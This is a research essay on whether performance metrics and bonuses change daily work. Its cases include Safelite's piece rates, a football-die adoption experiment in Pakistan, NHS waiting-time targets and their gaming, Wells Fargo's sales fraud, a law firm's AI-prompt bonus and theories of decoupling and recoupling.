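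All of these companies attracted attention because something went wrong. A refinery where a bonus helped prevent an explosion would not have been investigated in the same way, so these cases can't show how often safety bonuses fail. They are more useful for judging how bonuses are designed. BP and Transocean measured harm to individual workers when the greatest danger came from the plant or the well, and the TVA relied on a contractor to count the injuries that would reduce the contractor's own bonus. A larger bonus would have solved neither problem, and at the TVA's sites it would have made cheating more profitable.

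## When do new metrics and pay change daily work?

The clearest evidence of real change comes from jobs far below the executive level, where people can count results within hours or days. Windscreen installers in the United States, football makers in Pakistan and hospital staff in England all changed how they worked after their employer or government changed what it measured and rewarded. These studies also have stronger designs than most research on executive pay, and one is a randomised experiment.

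### Paying by the windscreen at Safelite

Safelite is the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In the early 1990s its new managers built a computer system to schedule jobs and coordinate deliveries of glass from central warehouses. The system also recorded how much work each installer did. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a Harvard Business School teaching case (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000), reports that installers averaged only 2.5 pieces of glass a day, although fitting a windscreen usually took less than an hour.

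In 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its installers in stages from an hourly wage to a piece rate, which averaged about $20 per piece of glass. Anyone whose piece-rate earnings fell below about $11 an hour, roughly the old wage, received that amount instead.

Lazear found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by 44%, and profits rose too, when Safelite moved its glass installers to piece rates. In the working-paper version (1996), he estimated a gain in output of about 43% after adjusting for the month and year. When he compared each installer only with himself, the gain was about 22%, so about half of the total came from the same people fitting more glass. Most of the rest probably came from a change in who worked there, although some may reflect the order in which Safelite moved people to the new plan.

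Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, also attribute about half the gain to sorting, meaning the change in who joined and who left, while Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, attribute the gain largely to sorting. The size of the total gain is also uncertain. Without any adjustment, average output rose only 20%, from 2.69 to 3.23 pieces a day. The larger estimate depends on adjusting correctly for the season, because storms and the amount people drive affect demand for glass.

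Sorting worked mainly through resignations and dismissals. After the switch, more installers left each month, except among the most productive. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, and nearly all of that drop occurred because people who took a lot of sick leave left and people who took less replaced them. A company that measures only its average output could easily mistake such a change in staff for a change in how its existing staff work.

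Safelite shared the gain with its installers. The same installer earned about 10% more after the switch than before, while the labour cost per piece of glass fell from $44 to $35.

The plan could have failed in several ways. Hall and colleagues report that the warehouse supplied the wrong part for 10% to 20% of jobs, and that installers lost time to bad directions, absent customers and bad weather. Warehouse and telephone staff affected installers' output but were not on the piece rate. The original design would have cut the guaranteed wage by about 30% after twelve weeks, and many installers saw the whole plan as a pay cut. During the period Lazear studied, a guarantee near the old wage protected them from most of these risks.

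However, the guarantee also weakened the incentive. At $20 a piece, an installer had to fit at least 23 pieces in a 40-hour week to earn more than the guaranteed $440 from glass alone. Repairs and small sales also counted, but Lazear reports that many installers still ended up on the guarantee. In those weeks, fitting one more windscreen earned them nothing extra. Lazear suggests that Safelite may have become less tolerant of installers who stayed on the guarantee, so some may have worked faster for fear of losing their jobs.

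### How Safelite handled defects

A piece rate rewards speed, so an installer might rush the job and fit the windscreen badly. Safelite discouraged this in two ways. Under one policy, an installer whose windscreen broke had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take another paid job. Under the other, the company assigned the repair at random to someone in the same shop, who did it without pay. Everyone knew who had done the original work, so colleagues pressed an installer who made many mistakes to improve or resign.

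Both rules depended on defects appearing quickly and on the company knowing who had caused them. Lazear says most quality problems at Safelite showed up soon, as broken windscreens. An installer would have faced no penalty for a fault that appeared only in a crash years later.

Even where defects are easy to trace, other aspects of quality may suffer. Silverman and Perekoppi, in *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, studied technicians at a large home-services company. Those on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but customers were less satisfied with them. Manufacturers have also moved away from piece rates in recent decades. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* attributes this to production in which the same workers do some tasks that are easy to observe and others that are hard to observe, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

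Performance pay can change less repetitive work too, though not for everyone. Hoffman and Stanton describe an experiment by Brown and Andrabi in a chain of private schools in Pakistan. The researchers asked teachers whether they would prefer a fixed raise or one that depended on performance, then randomly assigned some schools to each kind. The performance-based raise ranged from nothing or 2% for the lowest-ranked teachers to 10% for the highest. Under it, teachers who had wanted this kind of raise improved their pupils' progress by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had wanted a fixed raise improved it by only 0.01.

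### When an old pay rule blocks a better method

Safelite's new pay rule rewarded the work the company wanted, but in Sialkot, a centre of football manufacturing in Pakistan, an existing piece rate discouraged it. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) invented a die, or cutting tool, that wasted less artificial leather when workers cut the panels of a ball, and gave it to a random selection of manufacturers. The die could raise profits by more than 10%, according to Sharfstein (2014) in *Economists use soccer balls to study the adoption of innovative technology*.

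After 15 months, surprisingly few of the football makers were using the die. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that the ability of managers and employees, the size of the firm and the quality of its footballs did not explain which firms adopted it.

The researchers suspected the pay system. Most cutters and printers earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing by saving material, and the new die slowed them down, at least at first. Some told the owners that the die was no good, and an owner who relied on the cutters' opinion had little reason to insist on using it.

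Suppose a cutter earns $100 a month and the new die makes him 10% slower for three months. He loses $30, while the owner keeps all the savings on material. Compensating him would be worthwhile for the owner, but only if the owner believes the die works.

NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* describes a second experiment that tested this explanation among the firms that had received the die. The researchers randomly assigned some firms to receive only a reminder of the die's benefits. At each of the other firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a single payment of about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. In the example, $100 would cover the cutter's loss more than three times over.

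Because the researchers assigned the payments at random, this is the best evidence in any of these cases that an incentive caused a routine to change. The experiment also measured use of the new method directly, so nobody has to infer from output that the work changed. But the worker had to demonstrate the die in front of the owner, so the payment both compensated the worker and gave the owner reliable information, and it is unclear which led to the change. Watching an employee use the die may have convinced the owner more than a reminder from outside researchers would have.

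The payment was enough to get cutters past the period when they expected to lose money, even though the piece rate remained and still gave them no share of the saving on material. A board that adds a safety metric might likewise look first for an existing rule that penalises the person who has to use the safer method, such as a supervisor's bonus for uninterrupted production.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

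The National Health Service (NHS) provides hospital care free of charge and rations it partly by making patients wait. In 2000 the English government began to set maximum waits, publish each hospital's waiting times and impose strong sanctions on the managers of hospitals that did badly. Critics called the policy "targets and terror". According to the research organisation OHE, the government cut the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

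*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health system but did not adopt the policy. It compares how the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months changed in each country. If the proportion had fallen by 10 percentage points in England and by 2 in Scotland, for example, the estimated effect of the policy would be a reduction of 8 points.

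The policy reduced long waits in England relative to Scotland. Published and unpublished data both showed a reduction, though its size differed. The comparison assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, so it would also attribute to the targets any other improvement that occurred only in England. It also cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of publication or the threat to managers, because the government introduced all three together.

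Market-style reforms in the 1990s had not greatly reduced waiting times. The later policy replaced a vague aim with a number and let outsiders check the result at each hospital. This removed two of the protections that Meyer and Rowan thought allowed an organisation to keep a rule for show. Hospitals could still misreport their figures, but they could no longer assume that nobody would ask for them.

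### The four-hour target and deaths in emergency departments

In 2004 the government set a second target for emergency departments, where overcrowding was dangerous as well as unpleasant. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a requirement the government later lowered to 95%. Hospitals that missed the target faced financial penalties, and their managers could lose their jobs. But meeting the target depended on the doctors and nurses who treated the patients.

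The rest of the UK introduced similar targets soon afterwards, so a comparison with Scotland would have been less useful. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) instead used a method called bunching. Without a target, the number of patients leaving the department should change smoothly from one minute to the next. With the target, many more patients left just before four hours than expected, and fewer left just after. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the target from patients whose waits were well away from four hours, then compared this with what did happen.

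Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients to hospital. Admission stops the four-hour clock, so a doctor who was unsure about a patient had a reason to admit them instead of waiting for another test result. Deaths among the affected patients fell by 14%, although the extra admissions look like gaming and Gruber and colleagues agree that the target distorted medical decisions.

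*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the IFS, a British economic research institute, reports a smaller proportional fall in the share of patients who died within a year of their visit, from 9% to 8.7%. That still amounts to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, because the target affected roughly 5 million patients. Each additional year of healthy life cost about £20,000 to £30,000, similar to what the NHS pays for other treatments.

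Either the shorter waits or the additional admissions could have saved these lives. To find out which was more likely, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but not in those where admissions rose most. In VoxEU, they say this strongly suggests shorter waits were responsible but doesn't prove it. A separate study of more than 5 million patients in England also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. That study is observational, and very sick patients may wait longer for other reasons.

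Two emergency consultants, Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, defended the target in Medical Xpress (2017) because it kept patients moving through the whole urgent care system. An emergency department can't move a patient to a ward until the ward has a free bed, so meeting the target required people elsewhere in the hospital to work differently too. At Safelite, by contrast, the piece rate did not cover the staff who supplied the wrong parts.

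The improvement had limits. England has not met the emergency target since 2015, according to National Health Executive's *New research lays waiting time target failures bare*. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that by 2024 the NHS was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in its constitution handbook. The think tank argues for fewer targets, which should reflect how much care the NHS can provide.

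### Conditions for a change in daily work

The cases have five conditions in common, though they meet them to different degrees.

| Condition | Safelite | Football makers | English hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can observe the result | A computer recorded each installer's jobs | A worker demonstrated the die to the owner | Hospitals recorded how long patients waited |
| Staff can control it | Largely, apart from wrong parts, weather and absent customers | Almost completely | Partly, since they also needed beds and staff |
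| Enough is at stake | About $20 a piece, above a guaranteed wage | About a month's earnings, paid once | Managers' jobs and hospitals' money |
| A better way of working is known | Installers could fit more glass in the time they had | The researchers supplied the die | Staff could treat or admit patients sooner |
| Conflicting incentives are removed or outweighed | Installers bore the cost of bad work | The payment outweighed the expected loss of earnings | Sanctions outweighed the inconvenience and cost of acting sooner |

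Observation is the hardest to do without, because nobody can reward a result they can't see. But the football experiment shows that an employer needn't measure the final result all the time. The researchers paid for a demonstration of a skill rather than for each sheet of material saved. An employer could do the same with a safety procedure whose benefits are hard to count, as long as people keep using it after the demonstration.

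Staff don't need complete control over the result being measured. Safelite's installers couldn't control the weather and emergency staff couldn't control how many patients arrived, but both could still influence their results. Safelite's guaranteed wage also limited how much pay an installer could lose to bad luck. The NHS's later record suggests that control also depends on capacity. Sanctions can make a hospital use its beds better, but it can still receive more patients than its beds can handle.

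The stakes have to be large for the person whose work must change, even if they are small for the organisation. A month's pay mattered to a cutter, though it was a minor cost to the manufacturer. European executives have far more money tied to ESG metrics, but it averaged less than 5% of their performance-linked pay. The stakes don't have to be a bonus; hospital managers mainly risked their jobs.

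People in these cases didn't have to discover how to do the work better, so the cases can't show whether pay would have helped if nobody had known what to do. Knowing a better method isn't enough, though, because the football makers had the die for 15 months and most of them didn't use it.

The football experiment also provides the strongest evidence that conflicting incentives matter. Firms in both groups had the same die and piece rate, and adoption rose where the researchers compensated the workers. This happened without any change to the piece rate, so an employer doesn't always have to abolish the conflicting incentive. But compensating workers may cost more than removing the conflicting incentive, and the employer may have to keep paying if the new method is permanently slower.

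Only the payment in the football experiment was tested in a randomised trial. The other conditions are features that successful cases share, and a few successes can't prove that each is necessary or that all five together are sufficient. The known failures tend to lack at least one, which is some evidence that the conditions matter. Workers at the Texas City refinery could reduce their injury count without making an explosion less likely, and Transocean's executives had little at stake in the safety part of their bonus.

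### Why preventing rare disasters is different

An installer who fits 2.69 pieces of glass a day completes about 54 in a month of 20 working days. If his output rises by 20%, he completes 65, and his manager can see the difference in the next monthly report. But if a plant manager halves the yearly chance of an explosion, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of going 20 years without one rises from about 82% to 90%. The plant will probably go 20 years without an explosion either way, so the company can't tell from its accident record whether the manager has earned a bonus.

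The delay also makes it harder to hold someone responsible. Safelite could send an installer back to replace a broken windscreen within days. By contrast, Lazear and Shaw describe a bank that pays loan officers for the number of loans they sell. If borrowers default several years later, the bank may find it would have done better to pay the officers a salary. A disaster can take even longer to appear and can involve designers, maintenance crews, operators and managers, none of whom could pay for the damage.

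In the successful cases, the measured result was also close to what the organisation wanted. Safelite earned money from each windscreen, and patients benefited directly from shorter waits. Hospitals treat so many people that researchers could check whether shorter waits went with fewer deaths. A company that pays bonuses for reducing small leaks or overdue inspections has to rely on engineering knowledge to judge whether this makes a disaster less likely, because it has too few disasters to test the link.

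Parts of disaster prevention nevertheless resemble a hospital queue. At the chemical plant, for example, leaking joints are tagged and then wait for repair. The company could set a maximum wait for dangerous joints, publish each plant's record and hold its managers accountable for delays. It would also have to provide enough maintenance workers and stop penalising supervisors who shut down a unit for repairs. Under those conditions, the evidence from Safelite, Sialkot and the NHS gives good reason to expect faster repairs, but much less reason to assume that the company has chosen the joints most likely to cause a disaster.

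## Can a metric be fully used and still miss its purpose?

A plant that repairs every tagged joint on time may still be repairing the wrong joints. This is an example of means–ends decoupling, though researchers disagree about whether to call such a failure decoupling. They have documented it happening when staff manipulate the number, neglect work that nobody measures, or come to believe that the number is the goal.

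### How accountability moves the gap

Meyer and Rowan's theory assumes that outsiders prefer not to check what organisations do. Bromley and Powell argue that this has changed. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* points to the growing influence of management science and to rising demands for accountability and transparency, in areas ranging from the natural world to employee morale. An organisation under such scrutiny has to do what it announced. But if nobody knows whether an activity serves the goal, outsiders can verify only that the activity took place. The organisation may then have detailed records of its audits and training sessions but little idea whether they help.

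According to *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review of 60 articles, policies tend to go unimplemented where monitoring, evaluation and sanctions are lacking. Means–ends decoupling tends to occur where organisations implement and evaluate their policies, often at considerable cost, but the link to results is unclear.

When a metric is fully used but misses its purpose, Bromley and Powell expect more complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources diverted from core goals. A chemical company might set up a leak-reporting department, revise the metric every year because the danger hasn't fallen, and have its engineers fill in leak reports instead of inspecting tanks.

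Researchers sometimes mean different things by "ends". Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, studied strategic planning at 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a plan or were writing their first. They use "symbolic implementation" for a practice that becomes routine but has little to do with the organisation's core goals. By that definition, a bank's recycling scheme could be decoupled even if it recycles everything it is supposed to. For a bonus metric, it is more useful to ask whether it achieves its own stated goal.

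### Strict rules and the goals they miss

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that closing one gap can widen the other. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as fair-trade labels. He calls a field opaque when observers can't easily see what people do, measure the results or tell what caused them. Three things make a field opaque:

- **Tangled causes.** Poverty, for example, has economic, social and political causes that affect one another.
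- **Varied practices.** Producers in different places work in different ways, so a newcomer can't tell whom to copy.
- **Hidden behaviour.** A shopper can't tell from a piece of fruit how the grower treated the workers.

In an opaque field, some producers don't know how to comply and others only pretend to. The organisation that sets a standard therefore writes detailed, uniform rules, rewards those who follow them, sends inspectors and teaches everyone the same "best practices". These measures make producers more likely to comply, but a rule aimed at one part of a complex problem may make another part worse, a uniform method won't suit every place, and a farmer who finds a better method may not be allowed to use it.

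Many standards, for instance, ban child labour outright. Critics of Fairtrade reported that many small farmers thought enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide schooling. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to establish how long each child works and whether the schooling is real.

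Wijen proposes three ways to reduce the trade-off but doesn't think they can remove it. Rule-makers can work through the rules' side effects in advance, choose and train members who share the goal, and combine a few universal principles with separate rules for different local conditions. He expects less of a problem where results are easy to see, and Safelite's piece rate fits that expectation. The results of preventing rare disasters are harder to see.

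Wijen's argument is theoretical, and the examples were chosen to illustrate it. Some studies of sustainability standards have found real improvements, while others have found none. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance* reports some related evidence from foreign aid, where pressure to meet targets sometimes made agencies perform worse.

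### Is an ineffective policy really decoupled?

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object that using the term "means–ends decoupling" confuses ceremony with ineffectiveness. An organisation that adopts a policy for show is protecting its legitimacy, and outsiders who find out may punish it. A policy that people carry out without success is a technical failure, which calls for better design or better cost-benefit analysis. They add that goals aren't fixed points that means can drift away from, because people often discover or revise them as they act. They also consider Wijen's trade-off too static, since a company that makes a public promise may come under pressure to keep it.

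Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replies that Meyer and Rowan were themselves writing about means and ends when they described myths that present formal structures as rational ways to reach desirable goals. He accepts that symbolic policies can become real, but doubts that a standard's creators and adopters will ever fully agree, because their interests differ. For example, a company that adopted a standard to gain market access will still want to avoid costly pollution controls.

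Much of this dispute is about the boundaries of institutional theory, but the objection is also useful in practice. A metric that misses its goal isn't evidence that the company adopted it for show, and stricter enforcement won't fix a badly chosen metric. The two problems can occur together, for example if a company knows its metric doesn't work but keeps it because it impresses regulators.

### Companies that adapted their policies

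*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* compares four multinationals under the pseudonyms SouthMining, WaterCo, NorthMining and TobaCo. The researchers conducted 81 interviews and identified 13 social responsibility projects that had been carried out and had results they could assess. They counted a project as successful if both managers and the intended beneficiaries, such as local communities, thought it had achieved its aim. In three cases managers thought the project had succeeded but beneficiaries didn't, and the researchers accepted the beneficiaries' judgement.

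Projects failed more often at NorthMining and TobaCo than at SouthMining and WaterCo, where most succeeded. Outside pressure doesn't seem to explain the difference, because managers at all four companies named regulation as the main pressure and competitors as the least important.

The two more successful companies experimented by having local managers find out what was happening around their sites and adapt projects accordingly. SouthMining's head of central finance admitted that so many local initiatives didn't always add up to a consistent policy. NorthMining and TobaCo instead gathered information centrally and standardised their practices, but didn't adapt those practices in response to what they learned. Thirteen of the 44 interviewees at the experimenting companies said lower-level managers played a critical role, compared with one of 36 at the other two.

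These results fit Wijen's argument, but four companies are too few to establish that experimenting caused the success. Some of the evidence about beneficiaries' opinions came from the companies' own managers. The researchers suggest that incentives may get a policy carried out, but that adapting it to its goal may depend more on the company's culture. They add that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate. This is a problem for a board, because a plant manager given the freedom to look for the most dangerous leaks may use it to do nothing.

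### Gaming in English health care

Shorter waits in English emergency departments probably saved lives, but some NHS organisations also met their targets by manipulating the figures. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of this from the early 2000s, when the government gave about 600 NHS organisations annual star ratings based on about 50 kinds of targets. It compares the system to Soviet planning, in which three problems were common. Factory managers avoided beating a target by much, because planners would raise it the next year. Those already above a target had a reason to let their performance slip. Factories also neglected whatever the plan didn't measure, especially quality.

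Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40%. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the ratings, the worst had reached nearly 70%. But inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Without manipulation, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In some services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slower responses as on time. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also varied, from under 10% to over 50%.

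Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of treating them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. To meet a separate target for finding patients a bed, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

A survey of patients provided an independent check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember or count time in the ambulance, but a difference of 19 percentage points is a reason to audit the hospitals' records.

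Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They recommend independent audits, in-person visits and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will measure performance. Executives need to know a bonus target in advance, but a board can announce it without announcing the inspection dates.

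Their definition of gaming includes neglecting unmeasured work. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The shorter waits for new patients may have been genuine, so an audit of the waiting-time figures could have missed the harm.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

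The American bank Wells Fargo measured how many of its products each household held. The average was about six, and the bank aimed for eight. Customers with more products tended to be more profitable, so the number looked like a sensible measure of a good customer relationship. That pattern holds when customers choose products because they need them. But according to Goodhart's law, which Bevan and Hood cite, a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

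Branch employees had demanding sales goals that affected their pay and jobs. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, they put their effort into selling, because the bank counted sales but had no comparable count of how often an employee correctly told a customer not to open another account.

In a $3 billion settlement with the Department of Justice in 2020, Wells Fargo admitted that between 2002 and 2016 its sales goals and pressure from managers had led thousands of employees to break the law or act unethically. Some sold customers products of little or no value that they believed the customers didn't need and wouldn't use. These were real sales, and the metric recorded them correctly. Others falsified records or opened accounts without customers' consent, which was gaming the metric as well as fraud.

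The best-known figures on the fraud come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which reported in 2016 that, by the bank's own analysis, employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees, which came to about $2 million, or roughly $1.30 per suspect account, so most of the accounts were worth almost nothing to the bank. Nobody has a similar count of the useful work that employees neglected while pursuing sales.

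Wells Fargo treated improper sales practices as individual misconduct and fired about 5,300 employees for them over five years. Until late 2016, it kept the sales goals that encouraged those practices.

### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

Managers can also lose sight of the goal without cheating or deliberately neglecting anything. Accounting researchers use "surrogation" for the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. A plant manager who does this sincerely believes the plant is safe because the leak count is low, and sees no need to inspect the corroding tank. BP's managers seem to have made a similar mistake with their refineries' injury rates.

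In laboratory experiments published in 2012 and 2013, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had participants act as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Participants whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy were more likely to surrogate, or treat the measure as the strategy, than those whose pay depended on several. Participants who had helped choose the strategy were less likely to surrogate.

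These experiments isolate the effect of pay better than a case such as Wells Fargo can, but they don't show how common surrogation is among experienced managers. A drawback of using several measures is that each carries less weight in the bonus.

Surrogation and gaming need different remedies. If a bonus ends, an employee who logged leaks as "drips" to earn it has little reason to continue, but a manager who thinks the leak count is the same as safety may keep ignoring the tank. An audit that confirms the count would only strengthen the manager's belief.

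### One million prompts at a law firm

In April 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths (2025) said it would add £1 million to its staff bonus pool if employees entered a million prompts into Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, during the next financial year. It calculated that four prompts per person per working day would more than meet the target. Staff reached it over four months early, according to City AM's *Shoosmiths to give staff extra £1m after hitting AI target*.

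The firm counted the prompts and published the total internally every month. Law Society of Scotland's *Why Shoosmiths is offering a £1 million AI bonus pot this year* (2025) gives the firm's staff as more than 1,500, so a million prompts in under eight months is about four per person per working day. Many employees were evidently using Copilot regularly, so the plan was more than an announcement.

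It is less clear that the money made the difference. £1 million shared among the 1,300 eligible employees is about £770 each, but one extra prompt was worth less than a tenth of a penny to the person who typed it. Training, encouragement from colleagues and the monthly totals may have mattered more. Law Gazette reports that the payment also depended on the firm meeting financial goals. Without a similar firm that offered no bonus to compare against, nobody can tell how much Copilot use would have grown anyway.

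The count is an even poorer measure of whether clients got better service, which was the firm's stated purpose. A prompt that saves a lawyer an hour counts the same as one that tidies up an email. No evidence has emerged that staff typed pointless prompts to reach the target, but the total would look the same if they had. To judge whether clients benefited, the firm would need to compare the time, errors and client satisfaction on similar work done with and without Copilot.

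The chief executive, David Jackson, acknowledged at the launch that how well people used AI mattered, as well as how often. The count did show that personal assistants used Copilot less than other staff. Jackson attributed this to fears about their jobs, and the firm arranged sessions to reassure them.

For the following year, Shoosmiths tied a second £1 million to certificates at four levels of AI skill, as reported in City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot*. A certificate is harder to earn by typing pointless prompts and should be a better measure of how well someone can use the tool. But it measures what employees have learned, and clients benefit only if employees apply that knowledge to their work.

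## Does ceremony become real with time, and does real change last?

Managers who ignore a new target this year may follow it in five years, and staff who follow it now may stop once the bonus ends. Researchers call it "recoupling" when a policy once kept for show begins to govern the work. They have mostly studied it in one organisation at a time, so they can describe how it happens but not how often. The evidence on whether real changes last is stronger, and comes from thousands of English medical practices and a randomised experiment in Indian factories.

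### How a policy kept for show becomes binding

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country over several years. The agency had adopted a formula for allocating its budget, but its officials ignored it and used their own judgement. To keep up the appearance of using the formula, the agency hired people who understood it, and these newcomers believed that a formula was the right way to allocate money. As they gained influence and the older officials lost it, the agency began to use the formula.

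In this case, the change came through new staff. Even an empty policy can create jobs, and the people who take those jobs may believe in it. The chemical company might hire an engineer to compile leak statistics for its insurers, and ten years later that engineer might be running the plant and using the statistics to rank repairs. This depends on the engineer gaining authority over the work, which is less likely in the communications department, where some of the evasive firms in Crilly and colleagues' study kept their social responsibility units. Tilcsik studied a single agency, so other changes in the same years may also have contributed.

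Recoupling can happen much faster when someone with authority enforces the rule. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had accepted accountability as an ideal, but teachers ran their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began to monitor their work and hold them to the standards. The teachers described the result as "turmoil". They had lost the routines they relied on to know what to expect and what counted as doing the job well, and they came into open conflict with the principal.

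The teachers were largely the same people as before, and the ideal of accountability was not new to them, but the enforcer had changed. In Tilcsik's agency the people carrying out the policy agreed with it, whereas Hallett's teachers had to give up a way of working they thought was sound. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, cite Hallett's study when they warn that taking metrics too seriously can devalue professional judgement and damage morale. But we can't tell from the teachers' distress whether their pupils learned less. Supervisors at the chemical company would probably be upset too if it suddenly enforced a leak rule they had ignored for years, even if the rule was good.

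Ramoglou and his co-authors studied a case in which a metric came to control an organisation's work without anyone new enforcing it, first described in *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual* (2018). The organisation, which they call TDO, is a development charity that ran energy, food, water and anti-poverty projects in South-East Asia. People in donor countries had begun to question whether charities managed aid money well, so TDO's UK head office introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people its projects helped. It needed these figures to keep attracting donations and grants.

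The Asian office began to choose projects by how many beneficiaries they would add. It had previously developed small, experimental projects to suit particular places, and outside consultants thought it had done this quite effectively. Now it repeated existing projects to gain a few thousand more beneficiaries. It avoided advocacy, because the people who benefit from a policy change are hard to count and the results usually come after the planning period ends. Its health work was measured by the number of toilets, which rose, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health had improved. The director of Asian operations told the researchers, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure".

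Reporting drove the change at TDO. The office had to produce a number, and the simplest way to increase it was to do work that was easy to count. The office put the policy fully into practice and the work got worse, so this is a case of means–ends decoupling as well as recoupling.

Ramoglou and colleagues interpret the outcome as a misunderstanding. They argue that people who promote a metric often expect others to adopt it only ceremonially but can't admit this in public. Those who share the promoters' background understand this, while others take the instruction literally. The researchers recommend that promoters openly explain what the metric is for and how seriously to take it. They limit this advice to auditing and accounting practices, and exclude commitments such as protecting the environment or respecting human rights.

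This interpretation depends on what senior people privately expected, which is hard to establish afterwards. The advice also has a drawback for donors, who would be relying on figures that the staff regard as a ritual. TDO could instead have told donors what the count left out. A safety metric doesn't fit neatly into either of the researchers' categories, because it is an accounting practice that serves an ethical commitment.

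### Can a promise commit an organisation?

Announcing a policy may have some effect even if nobody has carried it out. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that "aspirational talk", meaning statements about what an organisation hopes to become, can stimulate improvement even if the organisation doesn't fully live up to it. They dispute the common view that any gap between a company's words and actions on social responsibility is a problem to eliminate.

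The argument draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning or apologising. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2019), by the same three researchers, applies two of Austin's distinctions to a company that announces a sustainability policy. The announcement is an act in itself, and because it is official it signals a serious intention. Its further effects depend on how listeners, including the company's own managers and staff, understand it and what they do about it. If the chemical company publicly promised to repair dangerous joints within two days, a union might quote the promise in a dispute, a supervisor might use it to justify stopping a unit, or nobody might mention it again.

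On this view a promise doesn't have to be sincere to have an effect. Christensen and colleagues set aside the speaker's state of mind, because it is hard to establish and doesn't decide whether the statement succeeds. However, they criticise earlier research, which treated talk as a form of action, for neglecting how difficult it is to move from talk to further action. Keeping a promise may cost a company more than it expected or conflict with its other goals. They think the link between talk and further action is uncertain at every stage, from exploring an idea to evaluating the results.

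*Investigating industry expert discourses on aspirational CSR communication* (Koep, 2017) reports 11 interviews with corporate responsibility managers and communication consultants, who saw aspirational talk as a way to commit the organisation and align people behind a goal, and considered verification crucial. The interviews are weak evidence that talk leads to action, because people who produce it for a living have an obvious reason to believe that their work matters. Their emphasis on verification is more informative, since it suggests that even they don't expect a promise to work on its own.

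A promise may also have less effect if managers keep repeating it. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers try to persuade themselves and others that the company is responsible, employees may at first pay attention and compare the claims with what they see. If managers keep doing this, the tension between words and practice leads employees to disengage. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that the period in which a promise can lead to change may be short.

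The opposing argument is that a symbolic policy relieves the pressure for reform. The best evidence for this is Westphal and Zajac's finding that companies with unused pay plans were less likely to reform their boards. In the same data, no company that left a new plan unused at first made awards under it later, which counts against the idea that empty policies become real with time. A promise about repairs may work differently, because employees can see whether the company keeps it and some of them want it kept.

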